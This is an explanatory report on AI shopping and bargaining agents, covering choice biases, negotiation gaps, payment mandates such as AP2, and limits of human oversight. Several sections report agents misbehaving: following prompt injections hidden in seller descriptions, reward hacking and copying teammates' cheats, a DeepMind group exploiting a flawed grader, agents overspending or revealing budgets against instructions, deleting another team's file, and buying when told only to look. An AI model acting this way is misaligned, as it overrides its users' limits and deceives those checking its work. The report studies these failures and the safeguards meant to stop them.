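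Goldman sees a conflict over how far the law should support websites that refuse access. If websites can make any visit a breach of contract, ordinary people could break the law without knowing it. But website owners need some power to keep out hostile software, and he expects them to claim more than they need.

A right of access could also create new gatekeepers. If Amazon had to admit every agent, Meta and OpenAI might come between Amazon and its customers and charge Amazon for access to them. The Forrester analyst Sucharita Kodali warned retailers about having to "pay a toll on someone else's highway", PYMNTS reported. The right would do most for competition if it also let people switch agents easily and take their data with them.

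The most defensible version would probably apply only to very large platforms, and only to agents acting for a platform's existing customers. The platform could limit how often an agent visited and refuse it if there was evidence of fraud, but could not refuse it merely because its user would see fewer advertisements. In return, the agent would have to identify itself. At present, an agent that does so is easier to block, so suppliers benefit from hiding their agents' identities.

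## How well do AI agents buy and bargain for people?

In experiments, AI agents generally prefer cheaper and better-rated products, but a badge, a place at the top of the page or a quick reply from a seller can also sway them. When agents bargain, the side with the weaker AI model usually gets a worse price. Newer models do better on some of these tests, though the most detailed experiments used models from 2025 or earlier.

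### Badges, positions and prices

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out what sways an agent's choice. An agent saw a page of eight similar products, such as toothpastes, and had to pick one. The researchers randomly ordered the products, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added or removed "sponsored" labels, "overall pick" labels and low-stock warnings. They collected between 3,700 and 4,000 choices each from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in the first half of 2025.

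They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score that adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews:

**chance of choosing a product = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all products on the page**

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "overall pick" badge added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^1.06, or about 2.9. The table shows how various changes would affect the chances of a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The price row is a calculation from the published coefficients.

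| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

Position also affected which products the agents chose. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move allowed a price rise of only about 17%. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped, and the bias remained when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. Telling them to put price first worked better, making them pay more attention to price and less to the badge.

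Some of this behaviour would be reasonable in a real shop, where a badge may indicate quality and the top row may hold the products most relevant to the search. In the mock shop both were random, so an agent that followed them gave up a lower price or a better rating and gained nothing. Allouah and colleagues didn't test people, who also favour the top of a page, so the study doesn't show that agents shop worse than their users would.

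Sellers can exploit these habits. When a second AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing features, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points. An update to the agents' model may also change what they buy, so a seller can lose customers even if no product or price changes.

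### Newer models

A later poster by the same team, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all released in November 2025. These models still avoided sponsored products, favoured the shop's own pick and differed in which positions they preferred. But the team finds that agents have improved at simple choices where one product is clearly best.

The most encouraging evidence on position comes from *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), which compared 7,000 shopping sessions run with five models to data on real shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people do and were less deterred by a low rank, but they had their own weakness of overlooking products in the middle of a list. Position affected their final choices mainly when they ran at low reasoning effort, meaning they did little computation before answering. Every model that overlooked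 the middle did so less at higher effort.

So the bias depends partly on how much reasoning the agent is set to do, and more reasoning costs the supplier more money. A free shopping agent might well run at lower effort than a paid one, and its user would have no easy way to tell. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about agents' choices in general. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, they call agents "strongly biased choosers" even though agents lack the mental limits that explain many human biases. The wide gap between the best and worst models in Visa's shopping test suggests that the choice of model still matters a great deal.

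### Agents on both sides of a market

A shop page can't answer questions, but a seller's agent can. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated markets in which assistant agents shopped for customers and service agents represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all of them invented. A purchase went like this:

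1. The customer's agent searches and gets a list of businesses.
2. It sends messages to some of them, for example to ask about prices or parking.
3. The businesses' agents reply and make priced offers.
4. The customer's agent accepts one offer and pays.

The researchers measured how much each customer gained:

**gain = value × fit − price**

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Value is set at twice the usual price. If a meal usually costs $20, its value is $40, so an agent that finds it for $18 gains its customer $22. If the agent instead spends $18 at a restaurant without the live music she asked for, she loses $18. This is harsher than real life because it gives no credit for the meal she still gets.

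GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result when each agent received the three best matches for its customer. Agents did worse when they had to do the searching themselves, although the leading models still beat a simple rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right menu.

Customers gained less when their agents saw longer lists of search results. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o (2024), 44% with GPT-5 (2025) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Economists expect agents to make searching easier, but that helps a buyer only if her agent uses the extra options well.

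All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it in 60 to 100% of cases and hardly ever choosing the third. This saves time and does no harm when the offers are equally good. But if sellers know that agents behave this way, they gain more from replying quickly than from offering a better price. Bansal and colleagues suspect this habit also helps explain why longer lists did damage, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first. A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by collecting offers and releasing them together.

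The researchers also had some businesses cheat by claiming fake awards, making up reviews, spreading scare stories about competitors or hiding commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, resisted almost all of these tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, but sometimes followed the most forceful commands. When a business used prompt injection, GPT-4o and two small open models often sent it every payment. The small models were also from 2025, so resistance seems to depend on a model's size as well as its age.

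The simulation left out defences that real markets have, including refunds, reviews and customers who don't come back. Its agents also learned nothing from one purchase to the next. A cheat in a real market might therefore do less well over time, though it could also keep refining its tricks.

### Bargaining with a weaker agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle with one another over real electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had estimated with GPT-4o. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Each pair had up to 30 rounds to agree.

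The researchers measured the cost of a weaker agent by comparing deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model from January 2025, with deals in which a weaker model replaced one copy. The weaker models were GPT-3.5, from 2022, and two small Qwen models from 2024. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1 to 2% more. Sellers with a weaker agent received 7 to 14% less, and their profits must have fallen by a larger percentage because their costs stayed the same. The average payment was over $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties probably largely determine these figures.

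A seller gains more than a buyer from having a good agent. Changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. A business can also spread the cost of a strong agent over thousands of sales, while a family may buy a car once in several years. For both reasons, consumers will probably have to bargain against strong models.

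Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how AI agents bargain over real people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, mostly for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking back with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the goods. One man's agent judged his taste in snowboards correctly but, not knowing what he owned, bought him one identical to his own.

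Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and carried out the deals from only one of them. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These gaps are 12 to 13% of the average price of $20. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

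The gap for buyers was much larger than in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, even though Opus and Haiku were released within two months of each other. One likely reason is that a used bike has no retail price to keep the buyer's and seller's offers close together. Most new running shoes have a fixed price, so a weaker agent can still choose the wrong pair but can't get a worse price by haggling badly.

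Claude also had trouble as a seller in Project Vend, an earlier Anthropic experiment in which it ran a small shop in the company's office. The shop lost money in the first trial, in 2025, partly because Claude let staff talk it into discounts and sold some goods below cost.

### Whether users notice

People in Project Deal generally didn't notice when a weaker agent got them a worse price. They rated the fairness of their deals from 1 to 7, with 4 as perfectly fair, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, the weaker model. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that could easily be due to chance.

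The survey was small and might have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. People may also have cared more about which things they ended up with than about two or three dollars on each. Still, Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets side by side. An ordinary shopper who uses one agent sees only the deal it made and has nothing to compare it with.

People also could not make up for a weak model by giving it tougher instructions. Some asked their agents to bargain hard, and others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Once Anthropic accounted for tougher sellers' higher opening prices, the instructions made no clear difference to sales or prices. The company notes that a study by Imas, Lee and Misra did find that people's prompts affect how well their agents do.

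If better agents cost more, people who can afford them will get better prices, and the others may never find out what they lost. The loss would be greatest for things people haggle over, such as used goods, cars and homes. On a $30,000 car, even a 2% gap comes to $600, far more than most people would pay for a month of a better agent. Someone who can rent a strong agent for a single large purchase would lose much less than someone who has to rely on the free one on her phone, but people would first have to know that the free agent was worse to see a reason to rent.

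### Keeping to a budget

Even a good bargainer can break its instructions. Zhu and colleagues told the buyers' agents never to accept a price above their budget. The small Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. The strongest bargainer, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, went over in 2.7%, while the much weaker GPT-4o mini did so in only 0.4%, although it also closed fewer deals. All the breaches happened when the budget was below the retail price, so the agent had to get a large discount or walk away.

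A payment system that refuses anything over the limit would stop these purchases even if the agent had agreed to them, but it wouldn't stop an agent from overpaying within the limit. Some agents with generous budgets told the seller their budget and then agreed to pay more than the retail price, even though their instructions were not to reveal the budget unless necessary. Agents with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of up to nearly nine percentage points. Part of that gap is automatic, since any deal within a budget below the retail price has to include a discount. But the researchers also saw agents settle as soon as an offer fell within their budget. Where prices are negotiable, it may be wise to give the payment system the real limit and the agent a lower one.

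### Cheating on a task

An agent can also appear to succeed by breaking the rules or fooling whoever checks its work, which researchers call reward hacking. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

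OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Rates can differ widely between models from the same supplier, as Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. The true rates could be higher if the checks miss some cheating. For this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the rates in its own cybersecurity tests as lower bounds.

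Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

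Rejecting the cheat did little to stop it from spreading. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These results suggest that cheats should be removed from the shared record as well as rejected.

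A case at Google DeepMind turned out rather differently. Researchers gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical problems and told them not to cheat, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents had solved 37 problems when one found a flaw in the grading program. It told the others how to exploit it, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. Only 14% of the agents cheated, and 24% refused and raised the alarm, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) reports. Those few cheats were still enough to spoil the whole group's work. The explicit ban may explain much of the contrast with Vaid's results, although the models and tasks also differed.

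### From tests to shopping

None of these percentages measures how often a shopping agent will cheat its user. Many of the tests use an automatic checker that the agent can fool, whereas a runner buying shoes will look at them when they arrive, though she may not check everything. An agent might leave out the delivery charge and report that it had kept to her £100 limit, or get her a student discount when she isn't a student. She could miss the extra charge, and she might even be pleased with the discount until the shop complained.

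*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes one argument for taking the tests seriously, that cheating on small tasks "points to larger problems in settings where the stakes are higher". This is plausible, but nobody can calculate from a score on storage files how often an agent would cheat when buying shoes. The ranking of models is more likely to carry over than the rates. Grok's shopping agent is especially worth testing because it came second to Muse in Forter's count of agent orders. It may run on a different model from the one Gray Swan tested, or have extra safeguards.

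Cheating is less likely to spread between shopping agents that work for separate households, because they don't normally see one another's work. A company's purchasing agents are more like Vaid's teams if they share notes on suppliers and past orders. If one agent gets round an approval limit by splitting a large order in two, the others could learn to do the same. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that dealings between agents could outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well.

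For household shopping, an agent that does more than its user asked may be a bigger problem than one that cheats. An overeager agent would buy the shoes when the runner had only asked it to look. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 6% as reward hacking. About four-fifths of the complaints described little or no lasting damage. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they come largely from sites that programmers use, so the shares may differ for shoppers.

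Shimizu and colleagues found that models often went ahead with a purchase when people would have held them back, so they designed a simple safeguard. A second, cheaper model receives only the shopper's main concern and the product information, and judges whether the information settles the concern. It isn't given the instruction to complete the purchase, so that instruction can't bias it towards buying. If it finds the evidence insufficient, the system lets the agent prepare the order but makes it ask the shopper before paying.

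## How can an agent prove whom it acts for and what it may do?

An AI agent can carry signed records that show which company is behind it, what limits its user set and which purchase the user approved. Engineers have published designs for all of these records, but few agents used the full set in late 2026. Agents placed most of their orders through shops' web pages, which usually have no way to accept a user's signed instructions from an agent.

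Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop can show that the order came through her account, the agent's supplier has her instruction not to buy, and the payment company has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. To settle the dispute, someone has to establish whose agent it was, what it was allowed to do, what the user approved and what records remain.

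### Signatures and tokens

A digital signature relies on two matching keys, which are very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even a single character of the message has changed. Software can also compute a hash, a short code that is in practice unique to a message, so one record can point to another by including the other record's hash. A token is a piece of data that a system accepts as permission, much as a hotel door accepts a key card. Anyone who steals a simple token can use it, so safer tokens work only for software that also holds a particular private key.

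### Whose agent is this?

A signed web request identifies an agent's supplier, and is much harder to fake than a user-agent string. It works like this:

1. The agent's supplier publishes a public key.
2. The agent's software signs each request it sends to a shop, including the shop's address and the time.
3. The shop checks the signature against the public key, and rejects the request if it is old or was meant for another site.
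4. The shop decides whether to admit the agent.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, uses signed requests of this kind. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Visa also keeps a directory of agents and that Mastercard lets only registered agents pay through its own scheme. Signed requests work on ordinary web pages, so a shop can recognise agents without building a separate interface for them. Signed requests would also have answered Amazon's complaint that Muse didn't identify itself, but Meta had little reason to make Muse easier to block.

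A valid signature shows that the request came from software with the supplier's key, but not who the user is. Birch, who writes about identity and payments, argues that registration with a card network gives a shop no portable, legally recognised proof of whom the agent acts for or what they authorised. When an agent buys for a company, the shop also needs to know that the company is real. If the agent's credential leads only to a shell company, he writes, it identifies nobody, even if it is properly signed.

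*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier with information that others may need, such as its safety certifications. If one runner's agent started ordering hundreds of pairs of shoes, a shop could block that agent without blocking everyone else who uses the same product. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also discusses tying an agent's actions to a person or other legal entity. The link doesn't have to be public, just as anyone can read a car's number plate but only some people can look up its owner.

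The payments industry calls these checks "Know Your Agent", after banks' "know your customer" checks. In *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, Ayers argues that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as that of the person or organisation behind it. Ayers runs a company that sells identity checks, but the point holds regardless. In September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International launched a joint framework for recognising trusted agents (The Straits Times, *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*, 2026). Each company keeps its own risk controls, so one network may still refuse an agent that another accepts.

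### What may it do?

People already give software limited access to their accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue the software a token so that users don't have to share their passwords. Fortune explains that in the shirt example, the user may have approved such a token weeks earlier. The token still permits a purchase today, although her latest instruction forbids one. The shop sees only the token, because the instruction stays with the agent's supplier.

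South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend OAuth and a related sign-in standard to deal with agents. Their design uses three linked tokens:

- **A user token** identifies the person.
- **An agent token** identifies the agent and describes it.
- **A delegation token** connects the two and states what the agent may do for that person, and until when.

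They also propose translating permissions written in ordinary language into rules that conventional software can enforce and an auditor can inspect. For the shirt, Fortune suggests limits such as searching for at most 15 minutes, buying nothing, and giving no other agent the power to buy. The user would see and approve the translated rules before the agent started.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that agents need stricter controls for tasks with irreversible effects, such as making a financial trade, than for tasks someone can undo.

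Taking permission back is harder than limiting it. The signature on a token remains valid after the user changes her mind, so a shop that checks only the signature will accept the token. The shop could check with the issuer each time that the token hasn't been revoked, but that adds a delay and tells the issuer where her agent shops. Tokens that expire within minutes avoid most of the problem, but a standing instruction to replace running shoes has to last for months. As a compromise, the issuer can record the long-lasting permission and give the agent a new short-lived token for each purchase. If the user withdraws the permission, the issuer stops supplying tokens.

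An agent may also hand part of its task to a sub-agent. The usual rule is that it can't give the sub-agent more rights than it has itself. If the runner's agent may spend £100 at three shops, it could let a sub-agent read prices at those shops for ten minutes but not buy anything. For spending limits, someone also has to keep a running total, because the agent could follow this rule and still give two sub-agents £100 each, which would let them spend £200 together.

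### What did the user approve?

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is meant to give shops and payment companies evidence of what a user approved. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of signed mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the amount, the recipient and the card. It goes to the shop's payment processor, the card network if one is involved, and the user's wallet provider, which supplies the payment details.

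The user approves both on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that runs on conventional code with no AI model. The designers require this because they assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker.

The shop signs the finished basket, which fixes its contents and price, whether or not the user is present. A user who is present then approves the signed basket, while a user who will be absent approves limits before the agent fills a basket.

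| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves | The exact basket and payment | Limits on the basket and payment |
| The agent signs | Nothing | The exact basket and payment |
| The shop checks | That her approval matches its basket | That the basket fits her limits |
| The wallet provider checks | That she approved this payment | That the payment fits her limits |

In AP2, a mandate is "open" while it contains only limits and "closed" once it covers a particular purchase. When the user is absent, the agent presents her open mandates together with closed ones it has signed itself. A shop that isn't sure it can meet her request can require her to come back and confirm.

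### A one-hour mandate for gold trainers

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a complete example of a purchase with the user absent. These are the main fields of its two open mandates, with the times converted from the computer format:

| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `acceptable_items` | SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold, women's 9 | The agent can buy only this product |
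| `quantity` | 1 | One pair |
| `allowed_merchants` | Demo Merchant | Only this shop |
| `amount_range` | 0 to 20000, USD | At most $200, counted in cents |
| `reference` | Hash of the open checkout mandate | Ties the payment to this task |
| `cnf` | The agent's public key | Only this agent can use the mandates |
| `iat`, `exp` | 02:12:37 and 03:12:37 UTC, 28 April 2026 | Valid for one hour |

Once the mandates take effect, the agent signs a payment of $199 to Demo Merchant from a card ending in 4242. It then signs for a basket containing one pair of the gold shoes, with standard shipping and 30-day returns. The wallet provider confirms that $199 is within the limit and that the recipient is on the list. The shop confirms the product, the quantity and its own name. If the shoes had cost $205, the wallet provider would have refused to release the payment details.

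The signing key in this example is named "agent-provider-key-1", which means that the agent's supplier signed the open mandates for the user. AP2 permits this. The user can instead sign with a credential from an outside issuer, but it is simpler for shops to trust that the supplier showed her the limits and obtained her consent. In that case, the signature proves only that the supplier vouched for her approval. If she says she was never shown the limits, the main witness will be the supplier, which has an interest in the outcome.

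The format also appears to mix units, and a programmer who confused them could raise someone's spending limit a hundredfold. The limit on a single payment is in cents, while the limit on total spending across repeat purchases appears to be in dollars. The documentation adds to the confusion by giving "100.50" as a sample value for the single-payment limit, which is supposed to be a whole number of cents.

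### What a signature cannot prove

AP2's documentation presents signed mandates as a solution to agents misreading requests or inventing product details. They solve only part of the problem, because the agent drafts the mandate. Suppose a runner asks for shoes for wide feet and the agent picks a narrow model. She sees the product's name on the trusted surface, doesn't realise the model is narrow, and approves the purchase. Every signature is valid and every check succeeds, even though the agent chose the wrong shoes.

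If an agent will buy something while the user is absent, AP2 requires it to first repeat back what it thinks she wants. This should work well when she wants her usual detergent, but it will help less when she delegated the choice because she didn't know which product to pick.

Many instructions also don't fit the available fields. Version 0.2 defines only two kinds of limit on the basket, the shops and the products. Payment mandates add others, including a total budget, a range of dates and a maximum number of repeat purchases. But there is no field for "after 800 kilometres", so the agent would have to judge that. There is no field for the returns policy either. The shop in the example happened to offer 30-day returns, but the checks would have passed even if it had offered none.

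Developers can define new limits. A shop must reject any limit it doesn't recognise. This is the safe choice, but it means more detailed instructions will work only at shops that have updated their software.

AP2's documentation also makes the more modest claim that enforced limits cap the damage from a bad choice. This is much easier to defend, since the user in the example could lose at most $200 on one purchase, whatever the agent misunderstood. Who should bear that loss is a legal question. The cap is weaker if an agent uses the same mandate twice. AP2 forbids this and expects the supplier's code to prevent it, but permits rather than requires wallet providers and card networks to reject duplicates.

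### What record remains?

After a purchase, the shop signs a checkout receipt and its processor signs a payment receipt. Each receipt contains the hash of the corresponding mandate, and both mandates contain the hash of the basket. An investigator with all four documents can show that they belong together and that nobody has altered them.

Getting all four may be difficult. The bank's side of the system has the payment mandate, which shows the amount and the shop but not the products. The checkout mandate stays with the shop and the agent's supplier. A bank would need to get the checkout mandate from one of them to decide whether the runner authorised these particular shoes. AP2 leaves retrieval, storage periods and dispute procedures to others.

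EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card standards, has proposed "Intent Services" that would let the parties to a payment register what a consumer authorised and retrieve it later (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). The framework is still a draft, which EMVCo has released for comment.

Even a complete set of documents omits the conversation in which the runner explained what she wanted. If the agent turned "wide feet" into a narrow shoe, the evidence is in the supplier's logs. Fortune argues that the supplier should keep the original request alongside the structured version so that investigators can compare them. Gong (2026) adds in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that records should show whether the seller delivered the service. AP2's receipts confirm that the shop and its processor accepted the order and payment, but do not record whether the shoes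 arrived.

None of these records would have helped with the shirt if the agent had used a saved card on the shop's website, because mandates protect people only where a shop or payment company requires one. A shop that required a mandate would have turned the agent away, since the user never approved a purchase.

### Two simpler protocols

OpenAI and Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol two weeks after AP2, for purchases inside ChatGPT. As first published, it lets an agent fill a basket at a shop through a standard interface and, once the user has confirmed, pay with a token. The token works only at that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time, and the shop charges it much like a card. This is easier for a shop to adopt than AP2, but the shop receives no mandate signed by the user, so it has to trust ChatGPT's report that she confirmed.

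x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, is for software that buys data or computing. It takes its name from a long-unused web code, 402, which means "payment required". An agent requests some data, the server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment in a stablecoin, a digital currency tied to the value of ordinary money. This suits purchases of a fraction of a cent. The signature shows that someone with the wallet's key approved the payment, but not who set the task or what limits applied. A developer can add AP2's mandates to supply that, and AP2's documentation includes a sample that does so.

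The protocols therefore overlap less than their number suggests. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises shops not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one.

### Privacy, lock-in and exclusion

AP2 limits what each party learns. A mandate can hide a field behind a hash, and the agent reveals only the fields that each checker needs. If the runner allows five shops, the one she buys from can confirm that it is on the list without seeing the other four. The $200 limit is in the payment mandate, so a shop that uses an outside processor doesn't need to see it. Keeping the limit private matters because agents that revealed their budgets in bargaining experiments sometimes overpaid.

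However, the agent's supplier still sees her request, basket and purchases. Google would hold many of these records whenever it supplied the agent or the wallet, but it doesn't receive them just by having designed AP2.

Accountability and privacy conflict most directly over identifiers. Aashis Luitel, who wrote the Fortune article, studied years of data-breach records for his doctoral research and found that an organisation's history fragmented whenever its identifier changed. An agent with one permanent identifier would be easy to trace after a dispute, but shops could also use that identifier to combine their records of its user. A supplier could reduce this risk by giving the agent a different identifier at each shop and linking them only when a dispute requires it.

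The choice of who signs for the user also affects competition. If shops rely on agent suppliers' signatures, each shop has to decide which suppliers to trust, and will probably start with the largest. Someone who runs her own open-source agent might find that no shop accepts it. A credential that belongs to the user would work with many agents, and she could keep it when she changed supplier. Europe may be able to provide one, since EU countries are due to offer residents digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that the European project WE BUILD and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, see these wallets as a foundation for trusted agents.

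Such wallets would not help people who lack accepted identity documents, a payment card or a recent phone. Requiring thorough identity checks behind every agent would prevent many of them from making purchases they can now make with cash. Birch points out that a shop usually needs only specific facts, such as that the buyer is over 18 and agreed to the purchase. Asking only for those facts would exclude fewer people and reveal less about everyone else.

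Small shops may struggle for a different reason. In Digital Transactions' *Is the Party Already Breaking Up?* (2026), the payments consultant Steve Mott warns that a shop may have to choose between being tied to one platform and paying to join every platform. He also notes that none of the 60 organisations that supported AP2's design was an individual merchant.

### Who writes the standards

Much of this work has now moved to the FIDO Alliance. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop standards for agents, starting from AP2 and from Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google to trace an agent's actions back to its user's authorisation. It says that members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its authentication group, with co-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta, and that members from Visa and Mastercard chair its payments group. CVS and Amazon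 give retailers some of the influence that Mott found missing, but none of the chairs comes from a consumer organisation or a small shop.

Amazon blocks other firms' agents, but its role still makes some sense, because a shop that wants to admit agents on its own terms needs a reliable way to recognise them.

Other bodies maintain the specifications that AP2 builds on. The Internet Engineering Task Force has published the basic format that AP2 uses for hidden fields. *SD-JWT-based Verifiable Digital Credentials (SD-JWT VC)* (Terbu, Fett and Campbell, 2026), which defines a credential format built on it, was still a draft in August. The method AP2 uses to chain mandates is one engineer's individual draft. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) hosts work on the Digital Credentials API, the browser interface that AP2 recommends for requesting a signature from a user's wallet.

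Governments have done less so far. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or write standards for checking that an agent's authority came from its user and for recording the agent's actions so that auditors can review them. Fortune notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence connecting the records of the different companies involved.

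Many banks can now accept payments from agents, but they may not have received many. Birch reports that Mastercard says all of its European card issuers can handle its agent payments, and that in July Visa announced live agent purchases in Europe with more than 30 issuers and merchants. A shop can declare support for AP2 in a public file on its website, as UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains, but the protocol takes effect only if the agent's platform supports it too. Google's documentation says that AP2 will become critical "in the near future", when users actually delegate their purchases.

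The people leading the work also say it is unfinished. In September, Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still had no reliable way to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that, in late November, rival AI companies were working together on common protocols for agents.

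## Can people supervise agents that act fast and pass work to other agents?

People can supervise a few purchases a week, but they check less carefully as approval requests increase, and they can't step in when agents deal with one another in fractions of a second. Most proposals therefore have people review only a few important decisions, leave the rest to software checks and preset limits, and use contracts to settle who pays for mistakes.

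### Approving every purchase

When an agent has to ask before it pays, its user can stop a purchase caused by a misunderstanding or by a command hidden in a seller's page. But she can judge only what the screen shows. Suppose an agent asks a traveller to approve a £200 flight on 12 May. The price and date look right, but the screen doesn't show that an hour ago the agent booked a non-refundable hotel from the 11th. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself.

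People also approve things they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group of 34 had to allow or refuse every action. They spent about eight seconds on each and approved 40% of the unrequested ones. A third of the group let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass, and 88% let it phone the airport to confirm the flight.

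The phone call was harmless and probably welcome, so some of these approvals may have been sensible. The money was imaginary. Still, it didn't help much when, for another group, an AI model screened the actions first and referred all seven unrequested ones to the user. People approved 46% of them.

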